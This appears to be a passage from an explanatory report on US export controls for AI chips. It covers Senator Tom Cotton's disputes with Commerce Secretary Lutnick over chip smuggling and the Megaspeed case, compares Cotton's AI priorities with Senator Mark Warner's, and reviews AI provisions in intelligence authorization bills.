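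Cotton's third letter, dated March 20, 2026 and co-signed by Huizenga, followed the Super Micro charges. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026) reproduces the letter. Cotton and Huizenga list earlier cases, including a black-market network whose alleged ringleader was days away from becoming a cloud company's technology chief when police arrested him. They also quote Lutnick's subordinates, repeating Kessler's iceberg remark and testimony by David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, that "yes, there is chip smuggling". They ask Lutnick to start carrying out parts of the Chip Security Act before it passes, including a requirement for technical measures to prevent diversion.

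No public reply from Lutnick to any of the three letters has surfaced, and Cotton later complained that Lutnick had not responded. Commerce was already investigating Megaspeed when the first letter arrived. There is no record of a Malaysian trial or of Commerce requiring the anti-diversion measures. Cotton also wrote to Lutnick about Chinese AI models in July and about a Chinese memory-chip maker in November.

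### Megaspeed and the Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026. He had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). US officials believed she was a spy. The board reinstated him on November 23, after Trump pressed for his return. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026).

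Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have administration officials reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Several Republican senators objected to the reinstatement. Kevin Cramer of North Dakota said the risk of extortion was reason enough not to rehire Huang (Kight, Solender and Santaliz, 2026, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia sparks bipartisan backlash on Capitol Hill*).

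The relationship and Megaspeed's large purchases are established. Cotton and Huizenga wrote in their March letter that the company had imported more than $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. The claims that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence and that Megaspeed moved restricted chips into China are still allegations. Any suggestion that Jensen Huang knew about diversion is also still an allegation.

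Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China," and said he never gave Alice Huang sensitive or confidential information (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. His statements leave open whether Nvidia should have known about any diversion. Under export rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and investigators can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts.

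### The break with Lutnick

Cotton turned on Lutnick publicly in a Wall Street Journal interview on November 20. He said Lutnick and his deputies had spent more than a year ignoring his warnings about companies suspected of diverting chips (Faisal, 2026, *Top Republican Senator Says Lutnick Ignored His Warnings on AI Chips Smuggled*). If Lutnick wanted his support, Cotton said, "perhaps he should have responded to my many letters". He also said Commerce had declined to blacklist Megaspeed and had held off tightening export rules, partly to avoid complicating trade talks with Beijing.

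Cotton advised Trump to nominate a successor quickly if he lost confidence in Lutnick, so that the Republican Senate could confirm one before Democrats took over in January. He did not call for Lutnick's dismissal, and Trump said that day that he still backed the secretary.

The charge that Commerce ignored the threat is too broad. Commerce and the Justice Department have said that the Megaspeed investigation began in 2024, before Cotton's letter and before Lutnick took office, and that Justice led the criminal inquiry. Lutnick could not properly have promised a senator the outcome of a criminal case. Cotton's letter may have contained nothing new to investigators.

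Cotton's complaint about the blacklist is stronger. BIS and the other departments that decide on the Entity List can add a company without a conviction if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe it is acting against US security or foreign policy. They may have held back because a listing would alert the suspects, a common concern during a criminal investigation, or for the sake of trade talks, as Cotton alleges. The public evidence does not show which, and Commerce did not respond to the Journal's request for comment.

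*Tom Cotton Vows to Pursue Trump-Era AI Chip Investigation* (Williams, 2026) reports that when a CNBC host asked Cotton on December 3 whether he would follow the investigation wherever it led, even if it involved members of the administration, he replied, "Without question." In a "60 Minutes" interview that aired three days later, he said "something went badly wrong" inside Commerce but that he did not want to jump to conclusions. Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Warns Commerce Chief Howard Lutnick* (2026) quotes him asking why "nothing really happen[ed]" until the Huang affair was in the headlines.

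Lutnick is due to answer that question before the Banking Committee on December 17. He initially backed away from a scheduled appearance, and the committee authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't come. He has since said he is willing to testify and has nothing to hide. Nobody has established any criminal wrongdoing by him or another senior official.

### The rule on rented chips

Commerce announced its first policy response to the scandal on November 15, three days after Huang stepped down. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had already described the rule as close to completion, so the scandal probably did more to speed it up than to prompt it.

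The new rule took effect on November 19. It requires a license to ship advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, well under half of what DeepSeek used to train the model underneath R1.

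The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator can't escape the limit by dividing the work among them. It also applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule also changes the smuggling route by adding license requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers headquartered in the United States. BIS will therefore review many purchases by local companies before the chips leave, though it will still have to identify shell companies among the applicants. Cotton had suggested faster customs clearance for companies that accepted tracking in Malaysia, whereas the rule adds a check on most non-American buyers, even those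 that accept tracking.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The wording suggests that the White House and Treasury had taken charge of the response, but it doesn't show whether they did so because Commerce had resisted.

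### Chips that China could buy legally

While Cotton was writing about smuggling, Commerce was licensing sales on a much larger scale. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, out of about 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the records on November 19, the day before Cotton's Journal interview. The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

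Half a year of approvals thus exceeded most of the think tank's range of estimates for a full year of smuggling. But the records mark the licenses "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). Sales seem to have picked up before Nvidia stopped them, since in November it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from H200 and related chips in China.

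Chips sold under license can also be diverted. Nvidia's applications named Maginfra and New Matrix, two companies that committee chairman Brian Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts", and every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) also reports that Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon defended the process, noting that BIS had approved only about one chip in four. Commerce points to the conditions it imposed in January 2026, which include customer screening by the Chinese buyer and independent testing in the United States.

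### Did Cotton object to the legal sales?

In May 2025, before the administration reopened the market, Cotton said keeping advanced chips from "the Chinese Communists" was not about business but national security. He warned Nvidia and other US chipmakers that they would face penalties for sending such chips to China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Firms Will Be 'Held Accountable' for AI Chip Exports to China* (2025). Taken at face value, his national security argument applies to licensed sales as well as smuggling.

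Two months later the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the weaker H20 to China. Lutnick linked the decision to talks with Beijing over rare earth minerals. In August the White House confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue. Axios (2025) reported that Moolenaar, a fellow Republican, questioned the legal basis and warned against giving the government an incentive to grant licenses. No comparable statement by Cotton from those weeks is known, and neither of his October letters mentions the H20 decision.

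In December 2025, Cotton tried to restrict more powerful chips by joining a bipartisan group of senators behind the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would have made Commerce deny licenses for certain advanced chips to China for 30 months, according to Cryptocap's *US Democrat senators attack Trump approval of Nvidia’s H200 chip sales*. Days later, Trump allowed sales of the H200, with the government taking a 25% cut. He announced this hours after the Justice Department had described its crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2025) pointed out this contradiction in a letter to Lutnick.

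Warner called the administration's export policy "haphazard and transactional" the next day. No public statement by Cotton on the H200 decision has surfaced, but he may have made one. Most Republicans were avoiding public criticism of the sales at the time, though some complained privately, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

Trump himself had announced the H200 decision, and licensed sales of the chip were official policy by the time Cotton wrote his March 2026 letter. Cotton and Huizenga did not object to those sales, and their press release said smuggling was undermining "the Trump administration's current export control policy". In the November interview, Cotton attacked Commerce for putting trade talks ahead of tighter controls, but he blamed Lutnick rather than Trump.

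## How do Cotton's priorities differ from Mark Warner's?

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee from 2021 until January 2025, when Cotton replaced him and Warner became vice chairman. He made his fortune in cellphone companies before he went into politics, and he co-wrote the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. Unlike Cotton, he also sits on the Banking Committee, which handles export controls.

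Most of Warner's AI proposals concern American companies and workers. He introduced many of them on July 21, 2026, in a package covering data centers, AI safety, jobs and national security. In a speech that day, reproduced in his office's *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he said Congress had "largely stood on the sidelines" while social media reshaped politics and childhood, and he warned against doing the same with AI. He also had local reasons to focus on AI. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and Warner made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). He won in November by nearly 23 points.

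### What Warner would require of American AI companies

The Secure AI Development Act, the main security bill in the package, would make developers give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release. They would have to supply the trained parameters and the software needed to run them. The NSA could offer advice but could not block a release or order changes, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). A company that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without that advice.

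A June 2026 White House order invites developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner would make submission mandatory. He argues that models that speed up science can also find software flaws and automate cyberattacks, so they "deserve a higher standard of security" before they become widely available.

The extra delay would be small for a company that already takes part. But the bill leaves open what happens if the NSA needs more than three weeks. The minimum fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could easily pay. The bill would also put copies of the most valuable American models in another place that foreign spies would want to break into.

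Warner's clearest proposal on manipulated media deals with sexual images. His SAFE AI Act would set up government-led tests of whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people. It would bar federal agencies from buying models that can, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). He has done less on elections recently. In 2024 he pressed technology companies to keep their promises to fight AI-made election fakes, but the July package has no election bill. His speech called for protecting "our democratic institutions" from deception, but the bill he offered for that purpose addresses fake content that could disrupt financial markets.

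Warner thinks jobs may become "the defining economic challenge of this new technology". He wants a fund for retraining workers, paid for by limiting a tax break that lets companies write off the cost of AI data centers quickly. A flaw in this design is that a companion bill would let developers keep the tax break by building to a strict environmental standard, so the fund would receive less money as more of them complied. Warner has worked on related bills with two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri on measuring AI's effect on employment and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a fellow Intelligence Committee member, on a commission to plan for it.

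Warner has also questioned how the government uses AI. After the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over the Pentagon's use of its models, he and five colleagues asked six AI companies what rules govern the military's access to their technology, according to his office's *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies' Engagements*. In August 2026, he and four other Democrats criticized the administration's review of new models as unpredictable and opaque.

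Cotton has no known proposals on regulating American AI developers or on jobs. In his July 2026 letter to Lutnick, he asked the government to support American open-weight models but did not ask it to test them.

### DeepSeek, smuggling and legal chip sales

Warner's first response to DeepSeek was cautious. "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" he asked reporters in the last week of January 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). He said the United States had to think through how to "preclude China from getting our most cutting-edge frontier models". He also saw "security concerns" in open-source software but doubted that anyone could reverse its spread. Cotton's letter a month later was instead about keeping Chinese models out of the US government.

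That September, Warner returned to the flow of American technology to China. He asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to address close collaboration between American companies and Chinese firms, including some on the Entity List, in open-source projects and technical standards bodies (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances*, 2025). Export controls on chips do not stop American and Chinese engineers from improving the same public code.

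Cotton has a much longer record on chip smuggling than Warner, having introduced the Chip Security Act and written three letters to Lutnick. Warner has no known public position on the bill. He may well support it, since Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, does.

Warner has been much more outspoken about legal sales. In July 2025 he and four other senior Democrats wrote to Lutnick to express "grave concern" about the decision to resume some chip sales to China, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration's Decision* (2025). In August they and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire asked Trump to reverse his decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips there in return for a fee. A week later Warner warned that letting advanced chips reach China "without restraint" would erode the value of American investment in chipmaking.

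Cotton and Warner differ more in their records than in their reasoning. Warner said in *Warner's Statement on Trump's Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025) that the AI competition with China would come down to "whose ecosystem drives adoption and innovation globally". Cotton made much the same argument seven months later, when he urged Lutnick to get foreign customers building on American models.

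| | Cotton | Warner |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Ban their use by federal agencies and contractors | Noted "security concerns"; no known campaign for a wider ban |
| Chip smuggling | Chip Security Act; letters about a suspected smuggler | No known position on the act |
| Licensed chip sales | Joined a bill to block them for 30 months; no known criticism of Trump's approvals | Opposed them in letters to Lutnick and Trump |
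| American AI companies | Wants them to offer open-weight rivals to Chinese models | Wants mandatory NSA access before release |
| Spy agencies' use of AI | Stresses "barring purchases from adversaries like China" | Wants AI adopted "in a secure and responsible manner" |

### The AI rules they passed together

The quotes in the last row come from joint press releases in which both men praised the same bills. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025), Warner mentioned AI and Cotton did not. Cotton again did not mention AI when the committee approved the next year's bill in May 2026. In the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Warner praised the bill's "support to and oversight of" the agencies' use of AI, while Cotton spoke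 of Chinese purchases and of returning the agencies to "their core mission". But Cotton voted for the AI provisions in both years.

Apart from its DeepSeek ban, the 2026 act deals mainly with how the agencies buy and check AI. Section 6602 requires officials to identify AI systems that several agencies could share. It also requires each agency to track how well its own systems perform. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* says lawmakers expect this tracking to include records of where the training data came from, real-world tests, and conditions for retraining or retiring a system. Lawmakers also want agencies to avoid, where practicable, public models containing information about Americans that the developer obtained unlawfully.

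The 2027 bill goes further, with 11 sections on AI. The committee approved it 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026. It is not yet law, but Congress could again attach it to the defense bill.

Two sections of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would help AI developers defend themselves. Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program at the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to share intelligence with American developers. The NSA could warn a company, for example, that foreign spies had entered its network, or that a Chinese firm was sending the company's model huge numbers of questions to train a copy on the answers. The bill limits the program to companies that supply the spy agencies or the Defense Department, and forbids it to set standards or requirements for AI development.

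Section 704 would have the same center offer a test-bed, a controlled setting for experiments, to outside researchers studying AI security. Companies could use it to test models before release. The Senate Intelligence Committee had proposed a similar test-bed for the 2026 act, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Its return suggests that the first version was dropped in negotiations with the House. Warner's bill, introduced two months after the committee vote, would make such testing mandatory for the most capable models, so voluntary testing is roughly the most that the two men have jointly supported.

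Sections 702 and 706 concern AI in lethal targeting, where agencies help the military decide whom or what to strike. An AI system might pick a building out of satellite images or infer a person's daily routine from intercepted signals. Under section 702, the director of national intelligence would have 60 days to review the policies for such uses and 90 days to review the workflows. Analysts would study how advanced models could introduce errors. A report to Congress would then list the tools and describe how much autonomy each has and whether a person must check its output before anyone passes it on.

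Section 706 would require labels on AI output used in targeting, so that a commander could tell whether an identification came from a model or an analyst. Neither section would ban any use of AI or require human approval of a strike.

Section 709 relates most closely to Cotton's dispute with the Commerce Department. It would require the director of national intelligence to give the president and the intelligence committees a risk assessment at least 90 days before Commerce licensed an export of AI technology. The assessment would cover the buyer's dealings with China, the technology's likely uses and the damage if it were passed on. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) applies the rule to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the parameters of American models. It also calls for an assessment before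 the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. Warner had criticized such deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates a year earlier.

The assessment would let Congress see the spy agencies' warnings before a sale instead of learning about the sale from records released months later, though it would not give the agencies a veto. It would also cause delays. Taken literally, the rule covers every license for an advanced chip, so analysts would have to write a report on a Malaysian company's routine order as well as on a sale to Tencent. Limiting the rule to orders above a certain number of chips or to buyers in certain countries would make it easier to carry out.

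Section 606 would place a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department to help protect the department from foreign spies. The director of national intelligence would staff the office and provide secure communications for briefings up to the top secret level. This could help the officials who review export licenses, because Chinese intelligence has good reason to target them and they need information about the buyers. But the office doesn't have to open until January 1, 2028, which is too late for the current investigation of Megaspeed.

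Section 612, which is outside the AI title, would extend the spy agencies' DeepSeek ban to products and services from any Chinese company on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a similar Treasury list. The ban would then cover Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's models, but it would cover Kimi only if one of the lists includes its developer, Moonshot.

Section 807 would prohibit payments to obtain national security licenses, including export licenses. It appears to rule out future deals like the one that gave the government a share of H200 sales. Warner praised the bill for banning "pay-to-play" transactions. Cotton also voted for the bill, and that vote is the closest he has come to opposing the terms on which Trump reopened the Chinese market.

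### Who objected, and to what

The committee does not identify who proposed most of these provisions. Cotton and Warner wrote the base text together, and members then added 22 amendments in a single voice vote. Some sections closely resemble Warner's July bills, though that does not prove he wrote them. One of these, Section 711, would keep models that have produced child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images off the spy agencies' systems.

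In his additional views, Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, lists the measures against the spread of AI technology to US adversaries among the priorities he "championed". That description fits section 709.

Cotton's additional views, signed by four other Republicans, are about sharing intelligence with Israel and keeping the spy agencies out of domestic affairs. They do not mention AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon, one of three Democrats who voted no, called the Commerce office "a wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion of the Intelligence Community". He also objected that the bill would put the office under an official who would no longer need Senate confirmation. His other complaints were about whistleblowers, location data and Cotton's refusal to allow votes on two classified amendments. Warner sided with Wyden in all three recorded votes on those matters and then voted for the bill.

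### Different beliefs or different jobs?

Warner's proposals reflect a belief that American AI can harm Americans through poor security, fraud or layoffs. Cotton's letters and bills treat China as the main danger. This difference probably has little to do with their current positions. Warner was already working on AI security in 2024, when his party held the White House and he was chairman. That year he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to track security flaws in AI systems. Party doesn't explain Cotton's silence on jobs either, since two other Republicans, Hawley and Rounds, worked with Warner on the subject. Cotton seems to give it a lower priority.

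Their jobs explain more of the difference on chip sales. Both senators have supported strict limits on what China can buy. Warner loses nothing by attacking a Republican president's decisions, and did so quickly. Cotton has to work with the administration his committee oversees, which may be why he has criticized Lutnick rather than Trump. His votes for sections 709 and 807 fit this pattern, because the sections would restrict future sales without requiring him to condemn past ones.

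A Democratic president's decision to license chips for China would better test the second explanation. The change of control in January will not provide such a test because Warner will still belong to the party opposing the president.

### The committee from January 2027

Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, 2027 with 56 seats. Seniority usually decides who chairs a committee, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate*, but the majority leader chooses the Intelligence chairman. Chuck Schumer of New York, the incoming majority leader, had not publicly named one by early December. Warner is the obvious candidate because he is the current vice chairman and a former chairman. In November he declined to commit to supporting Schumer as leader, according to Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026). Schumer nevertheless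 made him vice chair of the Democratic conference, a party leadership post, according to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026).

Warner describes AI as central to America's "long-term strategic competition with China", so the committee will probably stay interested in Cotton's main subject. But Warner thinks the United States will win by building "the most trusted models" as well as the most powerful ones, and he disagrees that safety rules would give China the lead.

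Warner's bills lapse when the current Congress ends, and he would have to reintroduce them. Other Democrats have their own plans, including a separate select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Mandatory testing would also need Republican help, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have, and Trump would have to sign the bill.
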